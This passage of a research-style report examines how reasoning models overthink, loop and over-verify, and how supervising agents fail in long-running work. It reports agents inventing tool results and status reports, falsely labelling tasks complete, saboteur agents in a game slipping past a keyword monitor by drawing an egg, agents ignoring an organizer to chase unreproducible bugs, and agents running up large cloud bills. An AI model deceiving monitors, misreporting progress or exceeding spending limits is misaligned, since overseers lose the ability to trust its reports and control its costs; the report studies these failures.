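| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | −11.4% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | −11.0% | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 | −12.7% | −8.9% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rare corrections mattered. The selective version kept accuracy within a point of the original but never saved more than 16.8 percent. The paper's headline saving of 20.3 percent comes from suppressing every recheck on one test. The selective version's small accuracy gains are also doubtful, because weighting the five test scores equally gives QwQ-32B a gain of 0.1 points instead of the reported 0.6.

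Ending the reasoning early is riskier. An existing method that stops at the first candidate answer shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 30 percent but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. Long and colleagues suggest the method also removed useful changes of approach.

The wording of the inserted statement, which was meant to prevent redundant checking, also mattered. When the statement was only "No need to check", the model sometimes began the same check again, which triggered the statement again and created a loop.

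### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. Looping was most common at low temperature, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next token. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and one from the same family with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. Models also looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to hard problems and 13 percent of those to easy ones.

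OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The smaller model looped in about 30 percent of responses overall, and the larger one in 4 percent. A perfect copy would have looped no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

They explain one way this could happen with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in the training text, the larger model takes the next step of a proof with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. The smaller model can't tell which of n plausible next steps is right. The best it can do is to divide the probability evenly among them, so each gets

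(1 − p)/n

Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its full probability, p. It becomes the most likely action when there are more than (1 − p)/p plausible steps. With p = 0.3 and five plausible steps, restating has a probability of 0.3 and each step has 0.14. A model that always picks the most likely action will therefore keep restating the fact, even though the larger model moved on 70 percent of the time.

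Something like this happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B had to arrange twelve letters in pairs and find the probability that the last pair contained a G. It kept repeating how a pair is formed. When QwQ-32B took over the same reasoning just before the final loop, it made substantial progress, so progress was still possible from that point.

Models can also loop by making the same mistake each time they start over. In another problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It made an error, reached a contradiction and started over, then repeated the error several times. Noticing the contradiction did not help, because each new attempt was likely to go wrong in the same place. Once a model has repeated a passage, it also becomes more confident that the passage should continue.

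Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues therefore call this fix a stopgap. Their explanation comes partly from small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, and they acknowledge that it doesn't capture everything that happens in real reasoning models.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested more models, including commercial ones, on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Some problems require long calculations, such as square roots to many digits, and others require tracking many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguished loops that repeat digits from loops that repeat statements. The table gives the percentage of responses with loops for some of the models.

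| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements | Either | Either, on AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7 | 8.7 | 22.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 19.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
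| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0 |

Loops of digits have little to do with self-checking, since models without reasoning training produced them about as often as reasoning models did. Loops of statements were rare in models without reasoning training, at under 3 percent, but ranged from 4 to 45 percent in the open reasoning models. They typically began when a model could not solve a problem but kept trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before a loop, and the model often rephrased the same ideas before repeating itself exactly.

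This does not prove that the self-questioning caused the loops, because a model that is already stuck would also write "Wait" more often. Reasoning did not always increase looping. Claude Opus 4.1 looped in 6.7 percent of responses with reasoning off and 4.7 percent with it on.

The commercial models in this test date from 2025 and almost never looped on ordinary competition problems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompting guides for their 2026 models warn about unnecessary verification but not about literal repetition. This evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that redundant checking is now a more common problem than looping for developers who use the leading models.

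### Agents that deliberate instead of acting

An agent can also spend too long reasoning when it could run a test. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 models that tried to fix real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. The paper defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning without seeking or using outside feedback.

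They describe three ways this happens. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and barely acts. In rogue actions, it sends several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In premature disengagement, it ends the task based on its own prediction of whether its solution will work. In the last two, the agent does too little of the checking that brings in new evidence.

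Claude 3.5 Sonnet read records of about 3,900 runs and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without knowing whether the fix had worked. Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. Among reasoning models, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of overthinking. But smaller models had higher overthinking scores and would probably have solved fewer problems anyway, so overthinking may account for only part of the difference.

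The number of reasoning tokens was a poor guide to overthinking. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had a slightly lower average overthinking score at high reasoning effort than at low effort (2.4 compared with 2.8). It also solved more of the problems at high effort, 29.1 percent compared with 21.0 percent, but the cost rose from $400 to $1,400.

Cuadron and colleagues found that running o1 twice at low effort cost less than running it once at high effort. Keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3 percent of the problems for $800. Three attempts solved 30.3 percent for $1,200. That is only 1.2 points more than one high-effort attempt solved, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the lower cost is a good reason to try fresh attempts before paying for longer deliberation.

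Changing how the agent issued commands was associated with a larger gain. When o1 used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Some apparent overthinking may therefore come from an awkward interface. Cuadron and colleagues note that the same change brought only a five-point gain on a different benchmark, so the new format may not explain the whole improvement.

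### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The experiments on software agents mostly concern wasted effort. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, instead looked for tasks on which extra reasoning makes answers worse. In one set of tests, they asked models to use a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let each model answer every question five times and compared the answers that followed shorter reasoning with those that followed longer reasoning.

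In one task, Claude Opus 4 had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange had. The prompt also contained irrelevant statements about probabilities. The model was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80 percent. The model's reasoning often included the simple answer partway through, then returned to the irrelevant material and ended with a wrong answer.

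Most of these distractions had little effect on OpenAI's o3, but it did worse when a trivial question resembled a famous problem. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models tried to apply the birthday paradox. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate here, probably because they made the famous problem harder to recognize.

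Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more strongly than sleep or stress did. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to the weaker factors, so its predictions got worse. Several other models showed no clear decline, and one improved. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, the decline largely disappeared.

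The results were more mixed on logic puzzles in which the model must work out, for example, who lives in which house. When models chose how long to reason, their longest answers were less accurate. In short answers, models tended to work through the clues in order, while in long ones they tried many possibilities and questioned deductions they had already made. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, the pattern was much less consistent. Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered.

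This difference matters because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong, so comparing its short and long answers can't show whether the extra reasoning caused the errors. The same caution applies to the most dramatic result. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest, but the drop did not appear when Gema and colleagues asked for specific amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task is better evidence because it appeared in both sets of tests.

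Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to reveal failures, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may resist the same distractions. But agents could face similar distractions in ordinary use, because they often work with long documents and search results that contain irrelevant material.

### Hard tasks that reward more reasoning

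On many difficult problems, extra computation still improves results. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) finds that sampling more answers, or dividing a computing budget more carefully, can substantially improve reasoning. A small model given more computation sometimes outperforms a much larger one. In *s1* (2025), a model reached 57 percent on AIME 2024 using about 7,300 reasoning tokens per problem, but gains from the methods tested eventually levelled off or ran into limits such as the context window.

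Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on several kinds of agent work in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94 percent on writing plans, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent and GPT-4o 20 percent. On calling tools with the right settings, GPT-4o scored 89 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored only 16 percent because it tended to invent results when live ones were unavailable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86 percent on calling tools, so reasoning at length does not inevitably cause this problem.

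The agents then used Reflexion, which adds a written lesson after each failed attempt. The stronger reasoning models came close to their best results after one or two rounds of reflection, while ordinary models often needed four or five. DeepSeek-R1's planning score had little room to improve, rising from 94 to 100 percent. Its tool-calling score, its weakest, stayed at 16 percent despite the lessons. Many of the tests had only 55 tasks, and the models differ in much more than their reasoning, so these comparisons show only a rough pattern.

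Tasks where longer reasoning helps usually need many connected steps, and the right answer is rarely obvious at the start. They also tend to give the model a way to test its ideas, such as the rules of a puzzle or the output of a program. Longer reasoning does the most harm when the first answer is easy, the prompt contains tempting but irrelevant material, and nothing in the task would expose a bad idea. More reasoning then gives the model more chances to abandon a right answer.

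The grade predictions are the clearest evidence for this distinction because the task and the models stayed the same. Adding examples gave the models something to compare their ideas with, and longer reasoning then mostly stopped making the predictions worse. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence because, with a set amount of reasoning, o3 improved only on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues. Difficulty and clear rules are not enough for longer reasoning to help, since even on these puzzles a model can use the extra reasoning to second-guess sound deductions.

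### What developers now advise

AI companies offer a setting, usually called effort, that lets developers control how much a model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says it controls how many reasoning tokens the model produces before it responds. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in the company's coding agent, effort also affects how much other work the model does in each turn, including its tool calls and the text it writes to the user.

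Telling a model to criticize its answer is different from raising its effort. A request to find mistakes implies that something is wrong, while higher effort just gives the model room to explore another approach or run another test. An experiment that raises effort therefore doesn't show whether self-criticism works, and a failed self-critique is not evidence that a model should reason less.

Several recent guides tell developers to remove checking instructions they wrote for older models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says this model verifies its work without being told, so phrases such as "double-check your answer" are redundant. Anthropic also recommends removing instructions to have another agent verify the work, as well as separate verification steps in the surrounding software. The guide says removing verification instructions saves tokens "with no loss in quality" but gives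 no measurements.

OpenAI found a similar tendency in GPT-6 Astra, which may run broader tests than a small coding task needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests prompting the model to complete the required checks, then repeat or extend them only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. This prompt keeps the first test, which can provide new evidence, and drops repetitions that probably won't.

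*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes a related change that Anthropic made to its product Claude Code. The standing prompt used to contain detailed instructions on code review and verification, which the model read even when it did not need them. Anthropic moved these instructions into separate files that the model can open when they are relevant.

This advice does not apply to every model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends asking Claude models, except Claude Opus 5, to verify their answers against test criteria before finishing, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in coding and mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes reasons more than a task needs, it suggests a prompt that tells the model to choose an approach and reconsider only if new information directly contradicts it.

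For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers to have the model set up a method for checking its work and use it at regular intervals. It adds that separate agents starting with a fresh context tend to do better at this than self-critique. This recommendation for more explicit checking seems to conflict with the advice for Claude Opus 5, but the two guides cover different models, and an undetected error in a task that lasts for days can affect a lot of later work.

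The advice on effort also depends on the task. Anthropic says that at higher effort Claude Fable 5 may gather more information and deliberate longer than routine work requires, but often produces its most rigorous results. OpenAI recommends the maximum setting on GPT-5.6 for demanding tasks that need more exploration and verification. GPT-5.5 reasons more efficiently than its predecessor, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to retest low and medium effort before choosing a higher setting.

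In an informal test in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, every effort level solved the same problems, and the extra time at higher levels went into rechecking and caveats. This is a good reason to use less effort on similar problems, but the test can't show whether more effort would help on harder ones.

Anthropic reports a clearer benefit from an instruction that, unlike "double-check your answer", specifies outside evidence for the model to check its claims against. When the company told Claude Fable 5 to compare every claim of progress with the result of a tool call, invented status reports nearly disappeared, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

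## What happened when agents supervised each other in long-running work

Benchmarks come with right answers, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a check fixes and how many right ones it breaks. An agent that runs a business or builds software for weeks rarely has an answer key, and bad supervision shows up as lost income, wasted days or a large bill. Most of the evidence on such work is case reports by the people who ran the agents. Readers can use these to work out what went wrong, but not how common the failures are.

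### A manager for a shopkeeping agent

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it worked alone, gave discounts too freely and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model.

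Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in their shared chat channel. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions required the manager's approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50 percent.

Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked for permission to treat customers leniently, Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount usually costs only part of it. Some of the requests may have deserved approval, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that Cash judged them badly. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the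 shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

The two agents also missed the same problems. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed months ahead. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared oversights to their running on the same model, which fits the finding that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

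Cash also made a mistake in its own figures. One of its progress reports listed revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

The agents sometimes kept talking at night long after they had run out of business to discuss. Anthropic's staff would wake up to find the conversation had drifted into "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius answered with an "ultimate final confirmation" and a list of completion metrics. Both agents declared the work finished, but each message gave the other agent something to reply to.

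Anthropic doesn't report what these conversations cost. The agents wrote to each other because they had to report to a manager, and they kept going because no rule required them to stop once they had reported. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with more forceful prompts.

### What improved the shop

One of the most effective changes was a checking instruction. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. In the first phase, it had given a low price and an optimistic date without this check. The new prices were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. The check made Claudius look up facts it did not have on suppliers' websites, whereas Cash mostly gave it another opinion from the same model.

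Other changes worked similarly. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling at a loss. A tool for creating payment links let Claudius collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also added an agent called Clothius to design and sell custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius did better than Cash partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Clothius took over part of the work, while Cash supervised work that Claudius was already doing.

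Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Anthropic can't say exactly how much each change contributed, because it also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The trial is therefore better evidence of how the manager failed than of how much the new procedures helped.

People also remained in charge of some decisions. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human for every purchase. Anthropic had to step in to install Cash as the new manager. During a vote on the manager's name, employees had persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for one proposal, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive.

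### A nine-day conversation

The night-time chats in the shop were accidental. *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes a deliberate attempt to create an endless conversation. The idea came from a false alarm, when an owner saw two agents replying to each other and shut one down in a panic. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

The researchers made four attempts with two agents, Ash and Flux, that ran on the open model Kimi K2.5. In each attempt, someone who did not own the agents gave the instructions.

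The first attempt to produce a loop failed. The outsider told Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed, which gave Ash a condition for stopping. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

In the second attempt, the outsider told Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file, so that each check would change the file. Ash started two background programs with no condition for ending and reported that the setup was complete. When the outsider asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

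The third attempt was closer to mutual supervision. Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects, but Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash identified the mistake precisely but did not intervene, and Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

The long conversation began on the fourth attempt, when the outsider told the two agents to answer each other's posts, and to give an opinion and ask something new each time. They kept exchanging messages for at least nine days. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux had scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

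The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. The earlier example of three agents debating school mathematics for five rounds used almost as many. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the conversation would cost 30 cents. The count may leave out some repeated text, because OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, adds their instruction files to the prompt on every turn. But even if the true count were a hundred times as high, the cost would be only $30.

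Routine check-ins could easily use more tokens than the conversation did. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes so the agent can go through a checklist and report anything that needs attention. If an agent read 5,000 tokens at each check-in, it would read about 2.2 million in nine days, 36 times the total for the conversation. In the experiment, software faults often prevented these check-ins from running.

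The relay instruction clearly caused the conversation, since following it meant that every message required another. A cap on replies would still have ended the exchange. An agent's own decision to stop may not be enough. In a separate episode, a researcher pressured Ash over a breach of privacy, and Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it kept replying whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to filter incoming messages or stop processing them.

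### A review process that finished nothing

McEntire, in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*, describes a comparison of four ways to organize agents on 28 programming tasks. Each arrangement had the same instructions and the same computing budget. GEN, a biotechnology magazine that interviewed McEntire, gives the full results:

| Arrangement | How the agents worked | Tasks completed |
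|---|---|---:|
| Single agent | One agent did everything | 100% |
| Hierarchy | Workers reported to one overseeing agent | 64% |
| Shared environment | Agents coordinated through a common workspace | 32% |
| Pipeline | Agents worked in sequence | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 28, 18, 9 and 0 tasks. The pipeline spent its entire $50 budget on planning and produced no deployable code. Its agents held meetings and reviewed each other's work, rejecting 87 percent of submissions. McEntire doesn't separate the cost of reviewing from that of the rest of the planning. But if every submission had the same 13 percent chance of acceptance, a piece of work would need an average of 7.7 submissions to pass a single review. Each resubmission would use more of the budget for another review, and usually for a revision as well.

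McEntire blames the way agents pass work along. Each one receives a shortened version of what came before, prepares its contribution to win the next agent's approval, and passes on an even shorter version. Eventually so much information is missing that even good work can't meet the reviewers' criteria. This could well happen, since GPT-4 rejected nearly all correct solutions to some puzzles even when given the full problem. But McEntire's article doesn't report an independent assessment of the rejected work, so some of the rejections may have been justified.

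A missing limit doesn't explain this case, because the pipeline had a firm spending limit that ended the run at $50. The limit kept the loss small but could not make the reviewers accept anything, so the fault must lie in the review process or in the work it received.

The single agent completed all 28 tasks and the pipeline completed none, a difference far too large to be chance. The cause could be a badly designed pipeline, and a different sequence of agents might have completed many of the tasks. The single agent's perfect score also suggests that the tasks were small enough for one agent, so a team could add little. The hierarchy's results are perhaps more informative for developers. It completed a respectable share of the tasks, but ten fewer than one agent did on the same budget.

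McEntire's preprint, *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), reports that coordination overhead rose from 25.5 percent with three agents to 69.4 percent with fifteen. If these are shares of all the tokens used, three agents use about 34 tokens on coordination for every 100 they use on the task, and fifteen agents use about 227. Overhead likely grows because the number of possible connections between pairs of agents rises from three to 105.

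The preprint also reports that the overhead was identical across models to four decimal places. Measurements of real conversations would almost certainly vary a little, since some models write longer messages than others. The figures may therefore come from a formula for how much agents have to communicate. If so, they illustrate McEntire's theory but don't test it.

In two later studies, McEntire added mechanisms meant to prevent this kind of dysfunction, but according to GEN, the mechanisms produced more of it. The problems included rejections with no factual basis and what McEntire calls "verification theater", where results look reliable but nobody has properly verified them. McEntire advises developers to use the fewest agents that can complete the task.

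*Agents of Chaos* cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges and escalating token use across seven systems for running teams of agents. Similar failures therefore occur outside McEntire's pipeline and OpenClaw, although the number of affected systems doesn't show what share of runs go wrong.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes a case much like McEntire's. It takes the failures in an existing catalogue of 1,642 recorded runs and sorts almost all of them into problems that any organization has to solve. This helps in looking for causes because it draws attention to who has which information and who is responsible for what. It is weaker as evidence for the theory, because a list of problems broad enough to cover every organization would probably fit most failures.

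### Looking for saboteurs

Instructions to watch other agents raise a different problem, because the watcher has to decide whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious. One example comes from the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how several agents there pursue a shared goal. Each has its own virtual computer and memory files, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

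In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes how AI Digest told 12 agents to build a role-playing game together. Every morning, each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs had to add a recognizable reference to an egg to the game without being detected. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

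A six-sided die would produce an average of two saboteurs a day, and none on about 11 percent of days. Some suspicion was therefore reasonable. But any particular agent had a five-in-six chance of being innocent, so an accusation without good evidence would usually be wrong.

On the first day, technical problems made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and other agents became wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the blank spaces in a script that GPT-5 had written and reported finding the pattern "EGG". Every other agent accepted this, and they voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which apologized even though it had never been a saboteur.

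Blank spaces in a long script can form many patterns, so an agent that keeps looking is likely to find one that seems meaningful. The unanimous vote added little evidence because the agents were all relying on DeepSeek's claim. The vote also resembles the debates in which agents gave up right answers when they were outnumbered. The team lost one of its 12 members for the day.

The agents also wrote software to scan new code for a list of words related to eggs. When a saboteur slipped in a word that was not on the list, the agents added it. The result did not depend on who ran the scan or what they thought of a colleague, but the scan could only find text. Claude Opus 4.6 got past it by drawing an egg shape. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded. Both succeeded on their second attempt, after seeing how earlier attempts had failed.

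Monitoring did catch four other saboteurs: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some were easy to catch. Haiku, for example, announced its plan in the group chat. Because dice rolls determined which models became saboteurs, the game can't show which models are better at deception or detection.

The false accusation came from an instruction to hunt for saboteurs with no rule about what counted as evidence. The limit on meetings restricted how often the agents could vote, but it set no minimum standard of evidence for a vote. Most working teams of agents contain no planted saboteur, so under the same instruction a higher share of their accusations would be false.

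An agent outside the team can also make such an accusation. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then pressed Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email setup, and it later posted about this on a social network for agents. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for deleting the password without authorization. But the password's owner had asked for the deletion, and the email was still in the mailbox.

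### Investigating faults that could not be reproduced

In an earlier week of the AI Village, the agents spent hours on checking that nobody had asked for, according to AI Digest's summary, *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies, so the details are less certain than those of the saboteur hunt.

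The agents' only goal for the five days was to hold debates. They completed ten, on subjects from universal basic income to autonomous weapons, but often missed their turn to speak. Some were busy preparing documents on their computers, although an organizer called Adam had told them to prepare in the group chat.

The agents also began to report faults in the platform. Adam told them that almost every earlier supposed bug had been a misclick or a misunderstanding, and that they should assume the same again. By the end of the week they had nevertheless stopped debating and were writing bug trackers, tests and memos instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly tried to file a report on the state of the platform, and when it had trouble sending the report, it treated this as further evidence that the platform was failing.

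The agents could not reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they tested. Claude Opus 4.1 recognized that this supported Adam's explanation, but the investigation continued. Intermittent faults can also be hard to reproduce, so some of those reports may have been correct. Even so, the tests gave the agents good evidence that many of their reports were wrong, and they did not use it to decide whether to continue.

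The agents did this despite a direct instruction to do something else, which a person repeated. No checking instruction caused it. The organizers had set no limit on how long the agents could spend on side issues. They relied instead on chat messages, which failed to bring the agents back to the task.

The same group handled another check well. A viewer sent them an email in Russian telling them to start debating. The agents noticed it looked suspicious, asked Adam whether it was genuine and declined to act on it. They had a specific question that someone outside the group could answer.

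### Where the large bills came from

The biggest reported bill for a single agent came from a different kind of case. In September 2026, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google Cloud. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a fuller account and traces the story to the same report.

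In Churchill's retelling, a financial company had an agent reconcile irregularities in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted entry, its record-formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions, because the company had let it change billing databases directly.

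The figures work out to more than four requests a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. An agent that waited for each response before making the next request could hardly work that fast, so many of the requests probably ran at the same time. The account is hard to check because the company is anonymous.

Churchill mentions no second agent and no instruction to review anything. In the loop, the agent was trying to correct itself, and it had grounded feedback, since the tool's failure was evidence that something was wrong. But the feedback did not help it fix the corrupted entry. The missing limit is the main explanation, because a cap on spending or failed attempts would have ended the run early whatever the agent was trying to do.

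In a better-documented case from May 2026, an agent had the job of scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, each with 48 virtual processors. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled the job. The operator asked the community for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

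This agent chose servers that were far too powerful, and it could do so because nobody had set a spending limit or required a person to approve the purchase. It was not stuck in a loop of criticism either. Comparing the servers' price with the needs of the job before starting them might have prevented the whole bill. The case gives some support for more checking, provided that it happens before the money is spent.

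Cloud billing alerts lag about a day behind actual spending (InfoQ, 2026, drawing on an account by the network engineer Lan Tian). An alert would have reached the owner of the DN42 agent when the bill was already in the thousands. It would have come too late to stop the accounting agent, which did its damage in less than an hour.

Companies may be losing much larger sums in less dramatic ways. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports that customers of the data company Databricks had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in a single month. Databricks had an interest in publicizing the problem because it was launching a product to control such spending. The total covers the customers' broader AI bills, and Axios doesn't say how much came from agents in loops or from agents checking each other's work.

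## How running systems decide when to stop

Every loop needs a stopping rule. Either the model or the surrounding software can apply it, and both can go wrong. Claudius and Seymour Cash declared their work finished and then kept writing to each other. The spending limit on McEntire's pipeline ended the run, but the agents had produced no working code.

Most systems use one or more of these rules:

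| The loop ends when | Who decides | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model declares the task complete | The model | It declares completion too early, too late or in the wrong format |
| A verifier passes the work | A program or another model | The verifier passes bad work or keeps rejecting good work |
| The run reaches a cap on turns or spending | The software | The cap cuts off useful work or allows many useless rounds first |
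| An output repeats | The software | The wording changes slightly each time, so nothing matches |
| Changes become very small | The software | The answer has settled on an error, or a tiny edit has just broken it |
| The agents agree | The models | They agree on an error, or they never agree |

### When the model decides

Developers often build agents on a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks and found that 13 relied on a signal from the model to decide whether to continue. Three left the decision to the software, and the documentation for the remaining one did not explain how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field, so the survey does not show what share of running agents work this way.

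CAMEL, a framework for conversations between agents, stops when the model's text contains a set phrase. Another framework, smolagents, stops when the model calls a special tool to give its final answer. The most common design, which Codex uses, ends the loop at the first reply with no tool call.

That design is simple, but a text reply may mean that the agent has finished, is asking a question, or is describing what it plans to do next. OpenHands, a coding agent, records all three as "finished", although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on scheduling and customer-support tasks under this design, 45.5 percent of the runs stalled because the agent wrote to the user when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add.

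Agents that had to report their progress by ending their messages with a marker for the current stage completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents under the simpler rule. Of the runs that required markers, 22.7 percent ended because a marker was missing and only 1.6 percent because the agent falsely claimed to have finished. The agents with markers also had longer instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference in task completion.

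Wang and colleagues separately tested how accurate such reports are. Models helped simulated customers with phone problems and labelled each message with the stage the task had reached. The labels did not control the loop. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
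| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

The older models were bad at labeling a task's stage partway through. Most of their wrong labels named an earlier stage, which would only keep a loop running. But among the five models that were weakest partway through, 10 to 18 percent of the wrong labels marked the task as complete. In one run, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, but the model signaled the end of the run with the speed at 27.5.

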